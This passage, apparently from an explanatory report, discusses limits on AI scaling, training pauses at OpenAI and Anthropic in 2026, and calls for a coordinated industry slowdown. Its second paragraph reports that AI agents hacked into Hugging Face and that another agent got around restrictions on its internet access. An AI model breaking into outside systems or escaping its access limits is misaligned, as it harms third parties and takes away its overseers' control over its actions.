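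Money would eventually run short even if chips and power did not. Epoch AI reports that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a $1 billion budget would pass $100 trillion, close to the world's yearly output, in a little over nine years. Growth in spending has to slow well before then unless AI makes the economy grow much faster. Investors currently pay for most of the expansion, so it also depends on what they expect AI to earn.

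Companies can also choose to pause training. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer of 2026 after discovering that its agents had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. One kind of training stopped for two weeks, and OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, and it shelved a model planned for release in October.

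These pauses were short compared with the doubling times of the trends. If time horizons double every four months, two weeks without any progress would set progress back by about an eighth of a doubling, and research continued during most of the pauses. METR's data run to October, so its estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic already includes the weeks when the company had suspended some training.

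A longer slowdown would need agreement among competitors. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down together. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed. Anthropic argues that if one laboratory stops alone, it mainly changes which company leads. To stop together, companies in several countries would have to verify that the others had stopped, and training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. Anthropic thinks such checks are possible in principle but notes that governments took decades to develop similar ones for nuclear weapons.
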